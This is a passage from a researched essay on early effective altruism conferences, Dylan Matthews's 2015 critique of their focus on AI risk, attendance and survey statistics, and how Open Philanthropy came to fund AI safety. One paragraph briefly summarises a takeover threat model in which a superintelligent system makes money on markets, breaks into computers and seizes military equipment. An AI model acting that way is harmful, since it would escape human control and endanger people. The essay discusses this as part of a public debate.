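Rob Bensinger, writing for MIRI, blamed the criticism on a common misconception that effective altruists choose between likely harms to the poor, less certain harms to animals, and unlikely global catastrophes. Bostrom's remark about a "low" probability had added to the confusion. MIRI thought a catastrophe was likely if nobody acted, so it did not want people to donate "just in case", and it expected those who strongly disagreed with its forecast to work on something else. The post also quoted Yudkowsky's argument that if one thing has only a tiny chance of affecting the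 fate of the world, something else probably has a larger chance, and people should worry about that instead.

Alexander later estimated the probability of the danger itself from a survey of leading AI researchers. They gave a 70% chance of human-level AI within a century, a 50% chance that superintelligence would follow, and a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. The product is 3.5%. Every number is disputable, and the researchers were guessing too, but their guesses are far above the tiny probabilities that give rise to Pascal's mugging.

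The argument also does not depend on there being 10⁵² future people. Matthews objected that his opponents counted the unborn equally with the living. Carey replied that a much weaker assumption is enough. If each of the next dozen generations matters only 10% as much as the present one, together they matter 1.2 times as much as the present one, even if the population never grows.

These arguments are persuasive about the danger but less so about the remedy. Carey briskly answered Matthews's doubts about AI, which took up only a paragraph. Matthews wondered whether human-level AI was possible, and Carey cited surveys of researchers who expected it within decades. Matthews doubted that intelligence alone would give a machine power over people. Carey answered that intelligence had given people power over animals, and that a clever enough system could make money on the markets, break into computers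 and take over military equipment. Matthews also suggested that AI might remain a mere tool, and Carey replied that a powerful enough tool would let one person rule everyone else.

A commenter asked for evidence that safety work could change the outcome, and Carey admitted that this was harder. He listed theoretical results from MIRI, donations from "eccentric billionaires", a popular book, dozens of sympathetic experts and meetings with the British and German governments. He wrote that none of this yet showed how to make AI safe. His comparison with elections is weakest here, because a campaign strategist can look up past margins and count volunteers, whereas Carey had no earlier case of anyone making a superintelligent machine safe. He had also said that people unsure of Matthews's propositions should put their guesses nearer 50%, but, as one commenter replied, nobody could sensibly give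 a $1,000 donation a 25% chance of success.

That commenter had attended the event at Google and said his experience was similar to Matthews's. People there "definitely used this reasoning", he wrote. He added that Matthews had accused only attendees, not MIRI, of endorsing Pascal's mugging. Carey conceded that the size of the stakes alone would persuade anyone who took expected value to its limit, and that some such people had probably come to the conference. He thought that if the argument annoyed even people at EA Global, its proponents should probably stop using it.

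Matthews therefore described the conversation at the conference accurately and was right to call the argument bad. But he mistakenly treated it as the main case for AI safety. The organisations working on the problem had rejected it, and several of their staff were there and could have told him.

### "A rounding error"

The phrase "rounding error" is literally correct on the astronomical figures. If $1,000 given to MIRI saves 10³⁷ lives in expectation, saving a billion poor people is worth less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth as much. But those figures only follow from the multiplication that MIRI disowned. MIRI's own grounds were that a catastrophe is likely and that people can work to prevent it. On those grounds, AI safety might still deserve the next dollar, but poverty would remain a huge problem rather than a rounding error.

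Hutchinson and her colleague said it was "not defensible" to dismiss the suffering of people living in poverty. They also argued that someone who cares mostly about the distant future should still value poverty relief, because healthier children grow into better educated and more productive adults, and the gains can last. Beckstead and Karnofsky had made versions of this argument before the first Summit. It shows that poverty relief has some long-term value, but not that it has as much as preventing extinction.

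None of the main replies denied that attendees had used the phrase. Kaufman granted that people "sometimes get obnoxious" about other people's causes. Another commenter, who had missed the conference, went much further, claiming that people and organisations used poverty to recruit newcomers and then steered them towards existential risk. He refused to name them, so the claim is hard to check. But he quoted an earlier complaint by Sasha Cooper that others often looked on members committed to poverty "as incomplete or fledgling EAs", which suggests that the attitude Matthews described was not limited to a few rude people at one conference.

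This charge holds up, as does a smaller one that the movement was "self-congratulatory", which CEA accepted was partly true. The phrase "a rounding error" was still in use in April 2026, when 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, quoted an academic named Berkey using it to explain how poverty compares with human extinction from a long-term perspective.

### Computer scientists in favour of computer science

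Matthews described the movement as "very white, very male, and dominated by tech industry workers". He said, at the risk of overgeneralising, that its computer science graduates had persuaded one another that computer science research was the best way to save the world. He thought the movement's make-up limited its thinking, and that the obsession with AI was one result. The London Review of Books drew on his article in its review of MacAskill's book, according to *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*. The reviewer was not surprised that effective altruism was popular in Silicon Valley, and named Thiel, Tallinn and Musk.

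Carey complained that critics called people worried about AI ignorant if they weren't computer scientists and self-interested if they were. The worried people were a mixture. Bostrom started as a philosopher. Russell was already a professor of AI when he decided, during a sabbatical, that Yudkowsky's concerns had merit. Yudkowsky had originally wanted to build AI and had to change his plans, the opposite of what one would expect from self-interest.

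Rob Wiblin addressed the charge again that December in *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves*. He wrote that the early believers in AI risk were mostly mathematicians, philosophers and people who worked across several fields, and that he had been studying genetics and economics. Computer scientists, he said, had if anything been relatively hard to convince. He also doubted that the belief was comforting. Most people who came to it early saw no clear solution and thought they were unqualified to look for one, and many became anxious and despondent. Nearly all of those he knew had previously believed they could do a great deal of good in another cause.

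Finally, Wiblin argued that nobody would find worries about AI more convincing if they came from chefs and musicians instead of computer scientists. If a critic discounts computer scientists because they have a stake, and everyone else because they lack expertise, nobody's judgement can count.

He was right that Matthews had picked the wrong profession. One reader suggested that Matthews should have said "math and philosophy", and another pointed out that a computer scientist after money or glory would do better in business. Most AI researchers weren't worried in 2015, as LeCun and Ng made clear at the end of that year. But some commenters on Wiblin's post defended a narrower version of the charge: people trained in computer science may see the danger correctly and still be too quick to assume that more computer science is the solution, when lobbying or regulation might work better. Another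 reader observed that researchers in every field believe their subject is very important, so their saying so is weak evidence either way.

Where a belief came from affects how much the agreement of many people should count, though it does not settle whether the belief is true. If fifty people have the same training, read the same blog and share friends, their support for AI safety is weaker evidence than the support of fifty people who reached that view independently. Matthews could have made that point without suggesting that anybody was serving their own interests. Alexander noted that a critic could equally tell Matthews, who cared a great deal about farm animals, that a movement hoping to attract more than white men should stop talking about chickens.

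### Whether safety research could hasten the danger

Matthews made this charge in a single sentence, saying he found it hard to think of any way to tackle AI risk other than doing more AI research, which might itself make the catastrophe more likely.

Carey's answer in 2015 was reasonable. Much of the work on AI risk was political or strategic, such as rallying researchers, briefing politicians and forecasting the technology. The technical part was supposed to make safety methods advance faster than capabilities. He thought it would be very odd if every one of these activities increased the danger.

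But they don't all need to increase it, because one large mistake could outweigh a dozen harmless projects. The blogger henryaj argued in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026) that something like this had happened. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, both early effective altruists, helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. They meant it as a safety technique, but it also turned language models into useful assistants, and so into products. A small group of effective altruists also worked out early how predictably such models improve with scale, which made it much less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training one. Amodei later co-founded Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies.

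That post makes a comparison to virologists who are right that a virus is dangerous and then let it out of the laboratory. Its author admits that other people might have made the same discoveries a little later, and defenders can point to safety work that has no obvious commercial use. Still, the first of these examples is what Matthews described, research done for safety that made AI more capable. That charge got one sentence in 2015 but has held up better than any of the others.

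### What Matthews has written since

By 2022 Matthews had co-founded Future Perfect, a section of Vox inspired by effective altruism. That year he wrote that finding the movement had changed his life for the better, and he praised it for following arguments even to unfashionable conclusions. He was still uneasy about its growing interest in the far future and its dependence on a few very rich donors. Later that year the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, wiping out the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of those donors. Matthews blamed an immature culture rather than concern for the far future as such, and wrote that philosophers could roam the cosmos but "the funders and advocates should be tethered closer to Earth".

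In December 2025 Matthews left journalism for Coefficient Giving, the former Open Philanthropy. On 15 April 2026 he posted a retraction on the EA Forum, writing that it was "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". At the conference he had met three people who he thought at the time were making a bad bet: Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of what goes on inside neural networks and later co-founded Anthropic; Amanda Askell, who now shapes the character of Anthropic's model Claude; and Buck Shlegeris, who founded the safety organisation Redwood Research.

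Matthews traced his error to two habits. He had assumed that if AI were that important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it, and their silence reassured him. He had also disliked anything that seemed futuristic. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but the idea of a machine that could outsmart a person seemed frivolous. He now gives much more credence to the people who saw AI coming, partly because some of them have continued to make good predictions. For instance, Leopold Aschenbrenner forecast in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and when Matthews wrote, it was on track for $650 billion to $700 billion.

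Matthews now works for Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety, which a sceptic might hold against his retraction. But Coefficient Giving's *Dylan Matthews* lists him as working on its Abundance and Growth Fund, a different programme, and anyone can see how AI has progressed since 2015. A more serious worry is that, eleven years later, he would be more likely to remember the three people who became influential, and he says he has forgotten some of the others.

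Matthews wrote that his mistake was dismissing the possibility that AI would prove hugely important, not failing to adopt his acquaintances' exact views of the danger, on which they disagreed with one another then and still do. He did not say that the wizard deserved his $10 or that poverty was a rounding error. On the EA Forum, one reader who had once thought AI "a nothingburger" sided with Matthews because the AI safety community had been right about AI's progress, but called the community's effect on the danger a different debate. Another reader had seen no strong evidence that the community's work had reduced the risk.

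## How much of the programme and the audience did AI risk account for?

Matthews thought existential risk dominated the conference at Google, while CEA later called the superintelligence panel a side event. Programmes, speaker lists and video lists provide a rough check on both descriptions, but all are incomplete for 2013 to 2015.

### Sessions by cause

A session here means one talk, panel, workshop or discussion with its own slot. Meals, receptions, posters and office hours do not count. Each session goes under the cause named in its title or description. Sessions that covered several causes or none, or whose subject is unclear, go in the last column. Global poverty includes health in poor countries. Meta work includes career advice, community building and choosing between causes. It also includes training in reasoning, because Muehlhauser had put CFAR under that heading.

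EA Global 2016, held in Berkeley, posted its timetable on a website where attendees could save the sessions they wanted. For comparison with the earlier events, ten of the schedules they saved list 89 different sessions in total.

| Event | Sessions identified | Global poverty | Animals | AI | Other existential risk, far future | Meta work | Other, mixed or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
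| Summit 2013 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| Retreat and Summit 2014 | 4 (MIRI's only) | Unknown | Unknown | 3 | 1 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mountain View 2015 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Melbourne 2015 | 14 | At least 3 | At least 1 | 1 | 0 | At least 1 | 8 |
| Oxford 2015 | 3 | 1 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 2 |
| Berkeley 2016 | 89 | 4 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 44 | 26 |

CFAR's 11 classes make up most of the 2013 row, and without them AI had one session in eight. Tallinn's keynotes in 2013 and at Oxford are both in the last column and may have been about AI. We can't work out a share for 2014, because MIRI reported its own talks and nobody seems to have kept a list of the others. The Mountain View row is also incomplete. *Effective Altruism Global*, an encyclopedia article, mentions question-and-answer sessions and talks on cause prioritisation research that are not among the 20.

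AI accounted for 5% to 7% of the sessions identified at each of the four events with enough sessions to judge. The counts are so low that one forgotten talk could double the figure, so they can't establish a trend, but they do rule out a programme mostly about AI.

They also show that poverty, animals and AI had one dedicated session each at Google. Scott Alexander's suggestion that critics had mistaken equal treatment for bias seems fairly plausible by this measure. Whether equal treatment was proportionate depends on how many effective altruists supported each cause.

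In 2013, one of the eight organisations that presented their work focused mainly on AI. At Google, three of the 16 (MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute) worked on AI or other existential risks, and five worked mainly on poverty.

### The main stage

Counting sessions gives a workshop for 20 people the same weight as Elon Musk's session, which most of the conference attended. AI risk's share of the headline slots was different from its share of all sessions.

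| Event | Headline slots identified | On AI | On the far future in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit 2013 | 4 keynotes | 0, or 1 if Tallinn's was | 0 |
| Summit 2014 | 1, probably Thiel's | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mountain View 2015 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Melbourne 2015 | 2 keynote speakers | 0 | 0 |
| Oxford 2015 | 2 featured speakers | 0, or 1 if Tallinn's was | 0 |
| Berkeley 2016 | 15 in Zellerbach Hall | 1 | 0 |

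The five big sessions at Google were MacAskill's opening and closing talks, Bostrom's keynote, Jacqueline Fuller's talk on philanthropy and the superintelligence panel. If nothing competed with these five and the other 15 sessions ran three at a time, someone who attended every slot would have seen ten sessions, including Bostrom's keynote and the panel. Those two would have made up 20% of the sessions that person attended, compared with 10% of the programme. The real timetable may have been less regular, but any timetable that scheduled nothing against the big sessions would have had this effect.

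AI was even more prominent in the advance publicity. Musk, Bostrom and Russell were three of the four speakers the organisers named beforehand for the event at Google. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization* recounts that Peter Singer later warned against letting existential risk become the public face of effective altruism. The organisers had nearly done that by accident in the summer of 2015.

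Saying that AI risk "dominated" overstates its share even of the main stage, where Fuller and MacAskill had three of the five slots. CEA's term "side event" is even less accurate. A visitor who attended the major talks and discussed them during breaks would have heard far more about AI than the list of sessions suggests.

### The 2016 conference as a comparison

A year later the main AI panel, "Risks and Benefits of Advanced AI", took place at nine on a Sunday morning. The panellists included Dario Amodei, Toby Ord, Max Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, who had moderated the panel at Google. EA Global also scheduled a talk by Chris Olah on concrete problems in AI safety, two MIRI workshops on technical research, and a session on AI safety for people whose main concern is preventing suffering.

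Animals had eight sessions at EA Global, more than any other single cause. They included a panel on ending factory farming and a talk on what the mind of the grey parrot implies for animal welfare. Poverty had four, but this count includes only sessions whose titles mention the cause. It leaves out Michael Kremer's "How much evidence is enough?" and a panel with Rachel Glennerster on using evidence in government, although both speakers are development economists. Including these two sessions would bring poverty to six, one more than AI.

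Seven of the ten saved schedules included at least one AI session. Six included the AI panel, the same number as included the panel on ending poverty. Ten people are far too few to represent a thousand attendees, and these ten weren't chosen at random. But most of them wanted to see an AI session even though such sessions made up about 6% of the programme, so a count of sessions may understate how much attention the subject got.

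The Berkeley organisers were reacting to 2015, so their programme shows what CEA wanted the conference to look like after the criticism rather than the natural level of interest in AI. Labenz wrote that people had found earlier events too focused on specific causes. This was one reason the team aimed to develop the movement as an intellectual community, with more attention to choosing between causes. The team also decided not to concentrate on famous speakers. About half of the identified sessions were meta work by the broad definition used here, and many of the others were about science or public policy.

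On diversity, Labenz said the team had made a point of inviting speakers from under-represented groups and had avoided all-male panels. She thought the process was much better than in 2015 but was still not satisfied. She gave no figures for attendees' gender, race or nationality, so it isn't possible to say whether the audience had become any less "white" or "male" than the one Matthews described.

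### What effective altruists supported

Nobody appears to have asked attendees in 2013, 2014 or 2015 which causes they favoured. The nearest substitute is a survey of the whole movement, which volunteers first ran in May 2014. *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, analysed the answers of 813 self-described effective altruists, who could support as many causes as they liked.

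| Cause | Supporters | Share of the 813 |
|---|---|---|
| Any of meta work, rationality and choosing causes | 616 | 76% |
| Global poverty | 579 | 71% |
| AI risk | 332 | 41% |
| Environmentalism | 317 | 39% |
| Other existential risks | 301 | 37% |
| Animals | 296 | 36% |
| Politics | 291 | 36% |

AI had substantial support well before Musk was on any programme, but poverty had 1.7 times as many supporters. The gap in donors was wider. In 2013, 211 people gave to the Against Malaria Foundation and 77 to MIRI, which was still the fourth most popular recipient.

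Environmentalism had nearly as many supporters as AI, yet none of the sessions identified at Google or in Berkeley was devoted to it. Muehlhauser had considered it for his 2013 list of focus areas and left it out. The programmes matched his list more closely than they matched the members' answers. But ticking a box takes little effort, and many of the 317 may have cared about the environment without thinking it a good use of the movement's money.

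Matthews's description "very male" was accurate. Of the respondents who gave their gender, 75% were men. The median age was 25, and 70% of the whole sample said they were atheists or agnostics. The demographic results do not include race, so they cannot confirm "very white".

The sample probably leans towards people who worry about AI. The volunteers promoted the survey on LessWrong and through mailing lists for the 2013 Summit, MIRI, CFAR and Leverage, but failed to get GiveWell or CEA to send it out. LessWrong was where 31% of respondents had first heard of effective altruism. Hurford and colleagues tried to measure the effect by comparing people according to the link they had followed:

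| How they reached the survey | Respondents | Support existential risk work | Median income, excluding students |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong | 288 | 45.5% | $50,000 |
| Effective altruism Facebook group | 165 | 40.0% | $29,400 |
| Personal contact | 121 | 33.9% | $19,091 |

They write that the groups did not differ significantly in their choice of causes, but their table marks the difference on existential risk as highly significant. The table is more plausible, given a gap of nearly 12 points between groups of this size. Still, a third of even the least enthusiastic group supported work on existential risk, so LessWrong readers cannot account for all of the support.

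The second survey went out in November 2015, three months after the Google conference, and asked people to name a top priority. .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists* covered 2,352 effective altruists and found that 37% chose poverty. Research on which causes to prioritise came second with 9.4%, so at most 9.4% can have chosen AI. The sample was still made up of people who were easy to reach, although the team released the survey first to the Facebook group, with instructions not to share it further, so that they could compare later respondents with a known group.

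The two surveys asked different questions, so the fall from 41% to below 10% does not mean that AI lost support. In late 2015 a large minority thought AI deserved some of the movement's effort, but few put it first. AI and poverty each got one session at Google, so AI was overrepresented relative to its support. A conference need not divide its time in proportion to support, and a less familiar argument may need more explaining, but the poverty campaigners who felt crowded out had reason to.

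### Why the audience at Google was probably keener on AI than the movement

Effective altruists in Silicon Valley were an unusual sample of the movement. Only 49 of the 590 people who gave a city in 2014, or 8%, lived in the Bay Area. *EA Survey 2017 Series Cause Area Preferences* (McCormick, 2017) found that 62.7% of Bay Area respondents called AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. The Bay Area had 3.7% of all respondents but 9.6% of those who put AI first. In every other place with more than ten respondents, the two favourite causes were poverty and prioritisation.

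Location would have had only a limited effect on a conference, though. If half the people at Google were locals and opinion was divided as it was in 2017, about 54% of the audience would have rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with about 45% in the survey as a whole. Location alone would have added about nine percentage points, enough for a visitor to notice but not enough to turn a minority view into a consensus. The same bias would have been much weaker in Melbourne, where the known programme leaned towards poverty and ethics.

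Conferences also attract committed members, who tended to care more about AI. *Have EA Priorities Changed Over Time* (Hurford and Barnett, 2017) found that people who had discovered the movement by 2013 were split roughly evenly on whether AI was a top or near-top priority, while later arrivals were less favourable. Among 184 people matched across the 2015 and 2017 surveys, AI gained a net 29 supporters and poverty lost a net eight. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reported that in a later survey, 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to a cause concerned with the long-term future, compared with 26% of the less engaged. These figures all come from after 2015, when AI was becoming more popular generally, so the difference may have been smaller at the time of the Google conference.

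Selective admission may have strengthened this tilt, but probably not by much. Labenz said that for 2016 the team looked for altruistic, curious and analytical people, a description that fits LessWrong readers well but also many development economists. CEA received 2,152 applications that year, had 1,052 attendees, and reported that 62.5% of accepted applicants took up tickets. This implies that it accepted at most about 1,680 people, or nearly four in five applicants.

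The makeup of the audience may have depended more on who heard about the conference than on who was accepted. In 2016, 32% of applications came from nominations by other applicants, and another 26% came from people who had heard about the event from someone in the movement. Recruiting through friends reproduces the organisers' own social circles, and in 2015 some of the organisers shared an office with MIRI and CFAR.

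Cost biased attendance in the same direction. Tickets for 2015 cost around $400 or $500 before financial aid, and people from outside California also had to pay for a flight. CEA thought flight prices were one reason so many accepted applicants did not buy tickets in 2016. Money was less of an obstacle for the LessWrong respondents of 2014, who had the highest incomes of the three groups and were also the most supportive of work on existential risk. Financial aid must have reduced this bias. In 2016 everyone who applied for aid received some, though Labenz suspected that the posted price had deterred people who were reluctant to ask for aid.

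The organisers' choice of speakers is the only influence that has both increased and reduced the prominence of AI risk. In 2015 the publicity around Musk may have drawn people who came mainly to hear about AI. In 2016 the organisers gave AI only one of the 15 identified slots in the main hall, although the surveys suggest that support for the cause was growing.

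## Did the meetings change what people and funders did about AI risk?

Support for work on AI risk seems to have kept growing after 2015, even though CEA gave the subject less of the main stage in 2016, so conference programmes can't have been the only cause. Their contribution is easier to judge by looking at particular people, most importantly Holden Karnofsky. He gave a keynote at the 2013 Summit and advised Good Ventures, a foundation with far more money than MIRI could hope to raise.

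### Karnofsky and MIRI in January 2014

On 16 January 2014, six months after the Summit, Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to talk about existential risk. Yudkowsky knew Karnofsky's views on the subject mostly from the Summit, and didn't know them well. He had just discovered that he should have been searching online for "global catastrophic risk", Karnofsky's preferred term. Muehlhauser said his last guess at Karnofsky's views had apparently been wrong too.

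Karnofsky wrote in his summary in MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* that confusion over the term "existential risk" took up much of the first nine pages of the transcript. He had thought it meant an event that kills everybody more or less at once, while the other two were using Bostrom's broader definition. A keynote and any discussion around it that week had not cleared up the confusion.

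Karnofsky then drew a graph of living standards and human control over the environment, flat for most of history and steep since the Industrial Revolution. He argued that nobody really understands why the line rose, so a disaster that knocked it back down should be about as frightening as extinction. In the transcript that Muehlhauser and colleagues published, Yudkowsky replied that an event with a 90% chance of depriving humanity of the galaxies is 90 times as bad as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but thought that nobody could estimate such chances well enough to use it. They agreed almost completely on climate change.

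Yudkowsky and Karnofsky disagreed about AI. Yudkowsky expected the future to depend on something that wasn't happening yet, such as an AI system that improves itself. Karnofsky thought people had got this far by doing good things without foreseeing the results, and that attempts to predict the whole course of events had a very bad record. He could therefore defend a donation for bed nets, though he conceded that it would affect the far future much less than MIRI hoped to.

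Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had the unusual worry that this kind of ordinary good work could do harm in the long run by speeding up economic growth. More researchers and funders can easily join in making AI more capable, but safety research is harder to divide up, so faster growth might speed up the dangerous work more than the protective work. They were much less sure of this than of the rest of their case.

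Karnofsky also complained about the supporters of existential risk work he usually argued with. They would ask whether he had read *Astronomical Waste* and say nothing more, although Bostrom's essay does not consider whether other people are already dealing with the problem. Yudkowsky agreed with the objection and suggested a joint statement. Karnofsky himself thought existential risk had "not nearly enough funding", though he wanted to look at more causes before deciding how neglected it was. When Yudkowsky asked how much money Karnofsky would need to control before he tried to fund work on bioterrorism, nanotechnology or AI, he answered, "less than Good Ventures has".

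By the start of 2014 Karnofsky was already inclined to fund work on catastrophic risks, but he did not share MIRI's views on AI. The Summit may have helped bring about the meeting, but it played at most a small part, because MIRI had published three earlier conversations with him.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

In 2016, Karnofsky explained his change of mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. He had first heard MIRI's ideas in 2007 and found them fascinating, but felt unqualified to judge them. Almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed them, and he assumed the experts had strong counterarguments that they weren't bothering to give.

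By 2012 Karnofsky thought he knew the main counterargument. MIRI expected advanced AI systems to be agents, which choose actions and carry them out. He thought they might instead be tools, which work out an answer and leave a person to decide what to do with it. None of the MIRI supporters he spoke to could explain to his satisfaction why agents were likely.

| Date | Event | Karnofsky's position on AI risk |
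|---|---|---|
| 2012 | He publishes a long critique of MIRI | Experts probably have good reasons to ignore it |
| July 2013 | He speaks at the first Summit | No clear record |
| January 2014 | He meets MIRI, and his staff begin a first investigation | Open to funding the area, unconvinced by MIRI's account of AI |
| June 2014 | He reports on the investigation | Researchers are probably neglecting a real problem |
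| Later in 2014 | *Superintelligence* comes out | Very surprised by how well people receive it |
| Early 2015 | His staff return from Puerto Rico | The danger is real, and he had misread the experts' silence |
| August 2015 | EA Global meets at Google | Already persuaded |
| 2016 | He makes the public case for funding | An outstanding opportunity for a philanthropist |

He began to doubt the experts after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues were not interested in MIRI's questions or feared looking unserious if they discussed them, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them.

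The biggest change came with Bostrom's book. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, but more clearly and carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. The critics did not impress Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference settled the matter for him.

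He also learned more about the technology, which weakened his earlier hopes. Reinforcement learning made an effective agent look easier to build than an effective tool, and deep learning produced systems whose workings people could hardly inspect.

Karnofsky mentions neither the EA Summit nor EA Global when he explains how his views on AI changed or why he came to think better of the effective altruism community. The conference at Google came too late to have changed his views on AI. He attributes his better opinion of the community to more contact in general, and links to the January 2014 conversation as one that changed his view. That conversation helped persuade him that key staff at MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute rarely relied on Pascal's mugging. They expected to show that the scenarios they feared had a probability of at least 1%, or at least 10%.

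The 2013 Summit fell within this period of growing contact, so it may have influenced Karnofsky in ways he later forgot or thought too minor to mention. A funder might also prefer to trace his decisions to books and investigations rather than to a house full of enthusiasts. But Karnofsky had little reason to hide a conference's influence, since he was quite open about social influence in general. He told readers that he shared a home with Nick Beckstead and had heard other people's views through him, and he judged his changing social circle a real but relatively minor factor.

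### Open Philanthropy's steps in 2015

Open Philanthropy was still part of GiveWell in 2015, and its first contribution to AI safety went to the Future of Life Institute's grants programme. Open Philanthropy's staff examined the programme's request for proposals closely before deciding to contribute. The Institute had announced the awards by early July, a month before EA Global opened at Google. Musk's gift had given Karnofsky a reason to hesitate, because he wondered whether the area still needed more donors.

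Open Philanthropy then hired Daniel Dewey on contract to map the field. Dewey moderated the superintelligence panel at Google either before or soon after he was hired. Open Philanthropy could have learned of him without the panel, since he had also been in Puerto Rico, where it had sent representatives.

GiveWell began work on its AI risk report in January 2014, paused for a time, and published it in August 2015. Its staff referred readers to *Superintelligence* and to the critical replies on Edge. They learned about recent progress mainly by talking to AI researchers. They also approached senior computer scientists and looked hard for anyone with a sophisticated argument that the danger wasn't worth preparing for, but found the arguments they met largely unconvincing.

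One part of the staff's reasoning is weaker than the rest. Many prominent researchers had signed the open letter that came out of Puerto Rico, but it was unclear how many of them worried about losing control of AI. The staff reasoned that if the signatories were worried, the problem should be taken seriously. If they weren't, they had signed without engaging with the question, so the people best placed to examine it were failing to do so, which was also a reason for concern. A sceptic could fairly object that neither answer would have lowered the staff's concern. The staff did list real doubts elsewhere. For example, narrower systems that only read scientific papers and proposed experiments might transform the world before anybody built a general one.

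The staff were evidently doing more than repeating what they had heard from the movement's speakers. They also considered dangers that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute had not made a major focus. Governments might use AI for surveillance, social control or war, and the expectation that one country would gain a lead in AI could unsettle nuclear deterrence. Dario Amodei, then a scientific adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that this might be among the most serious and least studied risks.

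Muehlhauser's move from MIRI to Open Philanthropy is weaker evidence of the meetings' influence than it first appears. He had written the movement's list of focus areas after the 2013 Summit and had spoken for MIRI in 2014. But he left in June 2015, before the Google conference, and MIRI told its supporters that he was going to investigate "nutrition science and other areas". The AI report recommends a collection of objections and replies that he had compiled, but notes that he had not done this as part of his job at Open Philanthropy. He and Karnofsky worked across the bay from each other and had been holding recorded conversations for years. The week they shared in 2013 could have strengthened their relationship without being necessary to it.

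### Musk and MacAskill

Elon Musk's acquaintance with William MacAskill is a better candidate for something a conference started. They met at an effective altruism conference in 2015, according to The New York Times' *How a Scottish Moral Philosopher Got Elon Musk's Number*. MacAskill said he got to know Musk better later through Igor Kurganov, a professional poker player and effective altruist who briefly advised Musk on philanthropy.

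The contact became public in 2022, when a court case over Musk's purchase of Twitter revealed his text messages. In March of that year MacAskill had texted him that Sam Bankman-Fried might be interested in buying Twitter and "making it better for the world". Bankman-Fried did not join the bid. In August Musk recommended MacAskill's new book, *What We Owe the Future*, to his 108 million followers as "a close match for my philosophy". MacAskill thanked him in a detailed thread that included many disagreements, such as whether people should settle space soon.

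An endorsement on that scale is valuable, but none of this was money or work for AI safety. Musk's gift for safety research came months before the conference. He helped found OpenAI in December 2015, but he had already feared what Google might build before he visited its campus. Seven years later, The New York Times wrote that he had still not officially joined the movement, so the organisers had failed to recruit him. The movement was already well funded, but with an estimated $220 billion, Musk could have made it the leading force in philanthropy by himself.

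A lunch in 2012, a year before the first Summit, led to more giving than anything known to have come out of the Google conference. MacAskill met Bankman-Fried, then a student at MIT who wanted to work on animal welfare, and suggested that he might do more good by earning to give. Bankman-Fried asked several animal charities whether they would prefer his time or his money, and they chose the money. By the autumn of 2022 his foundation had given away $140 million. Of that, $90 million went through a fund for long-term causes, nine times Musk's gift. FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed soon afterwards.

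### People who say that attending changed their lives

Some attendees have described how the meetings changed their careers, but the accounts of the 2015 conferences are not about AI. Several appear in the Centre for Effective Altruism's *10 Years of EA Global* (2025), a collection of anniversary recollections. One reader recalled arriving at the Melbourne conference knowing nobody and later working with many of the people in the conference photograph. The talk this reader remembered best was about how hard it is to improve the world. Julia Wise, who now works on community health at the Centre, remembered someone at the first EA Global describing a future with local groups all over the world.

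Some effects of later conferences are easier to trace. Angelina Li volunteered in Boston in 2017, and Amy Labenz noted that she had done well. Five years later Labenz invited her to consider a job on the events team. Li then put the Shrimp Welfare Project on a panel in London in 2022. Rob Wiblin saw its potential and interviewed the founders for the 80,000 Hours podcast, and the charity began to get much more attention. At least two of these steps depended on a conference.

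These memories come mostly from staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), in a post that also invites readers to apply for the next event. People whose lives a conference did not change had no reason to write in. CEA also reports that attendees rate EA Global as five to six times as valuable as the best alternative use of their time, but they had to estimate the value of an alternative they never experienced.

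Pledges are better evidence, because people make them on the spot. *Building sustainable momentum* (Zach and Oscar, 2026) reports that at the New York conference in October 2025, 41 people pledged to give away 10% of their income and 37 took a trial pledge. Giving What We Can estimates that each full pledge leads to $15,000 of extra effective giving over the years, and counts a trial pledge as a tenth of that. By this estimate, the pledges made that weekend are worth about $670,000. A conference can therefore change what people do with their money, but pledgers choose their own causes, and nobody has comparable figures for 2015.

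Dylan Matthews is the best-documented case of a person whom the Google conference exposed to AI risk, and it pushed him the wrong way.

### Whether the book, the technology and private talks were enough

The rival explanation is convincing in Karnofsky's case. Without the Summits or EA Global, Bostrom would still have published his book, deep learning would still have advanced, and Karnofsky would still have lived with Beckstead and argued with Yudkowsky. It is hard to find a decision by Open Philanthropy in 2015 that depended on either conference series.

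One gathering, the Puerto Rico meeting, did matter to Karnofsky because of who attended. He wanted to know whether AI researchers had a decisive objection that they had never written down. A closed meeting with many of them present was a good place for such an objection to come up, and according to all the reports he received, none did. He could not have learned this from the panel at Google, because its four speakers already agreed that the danger was real.

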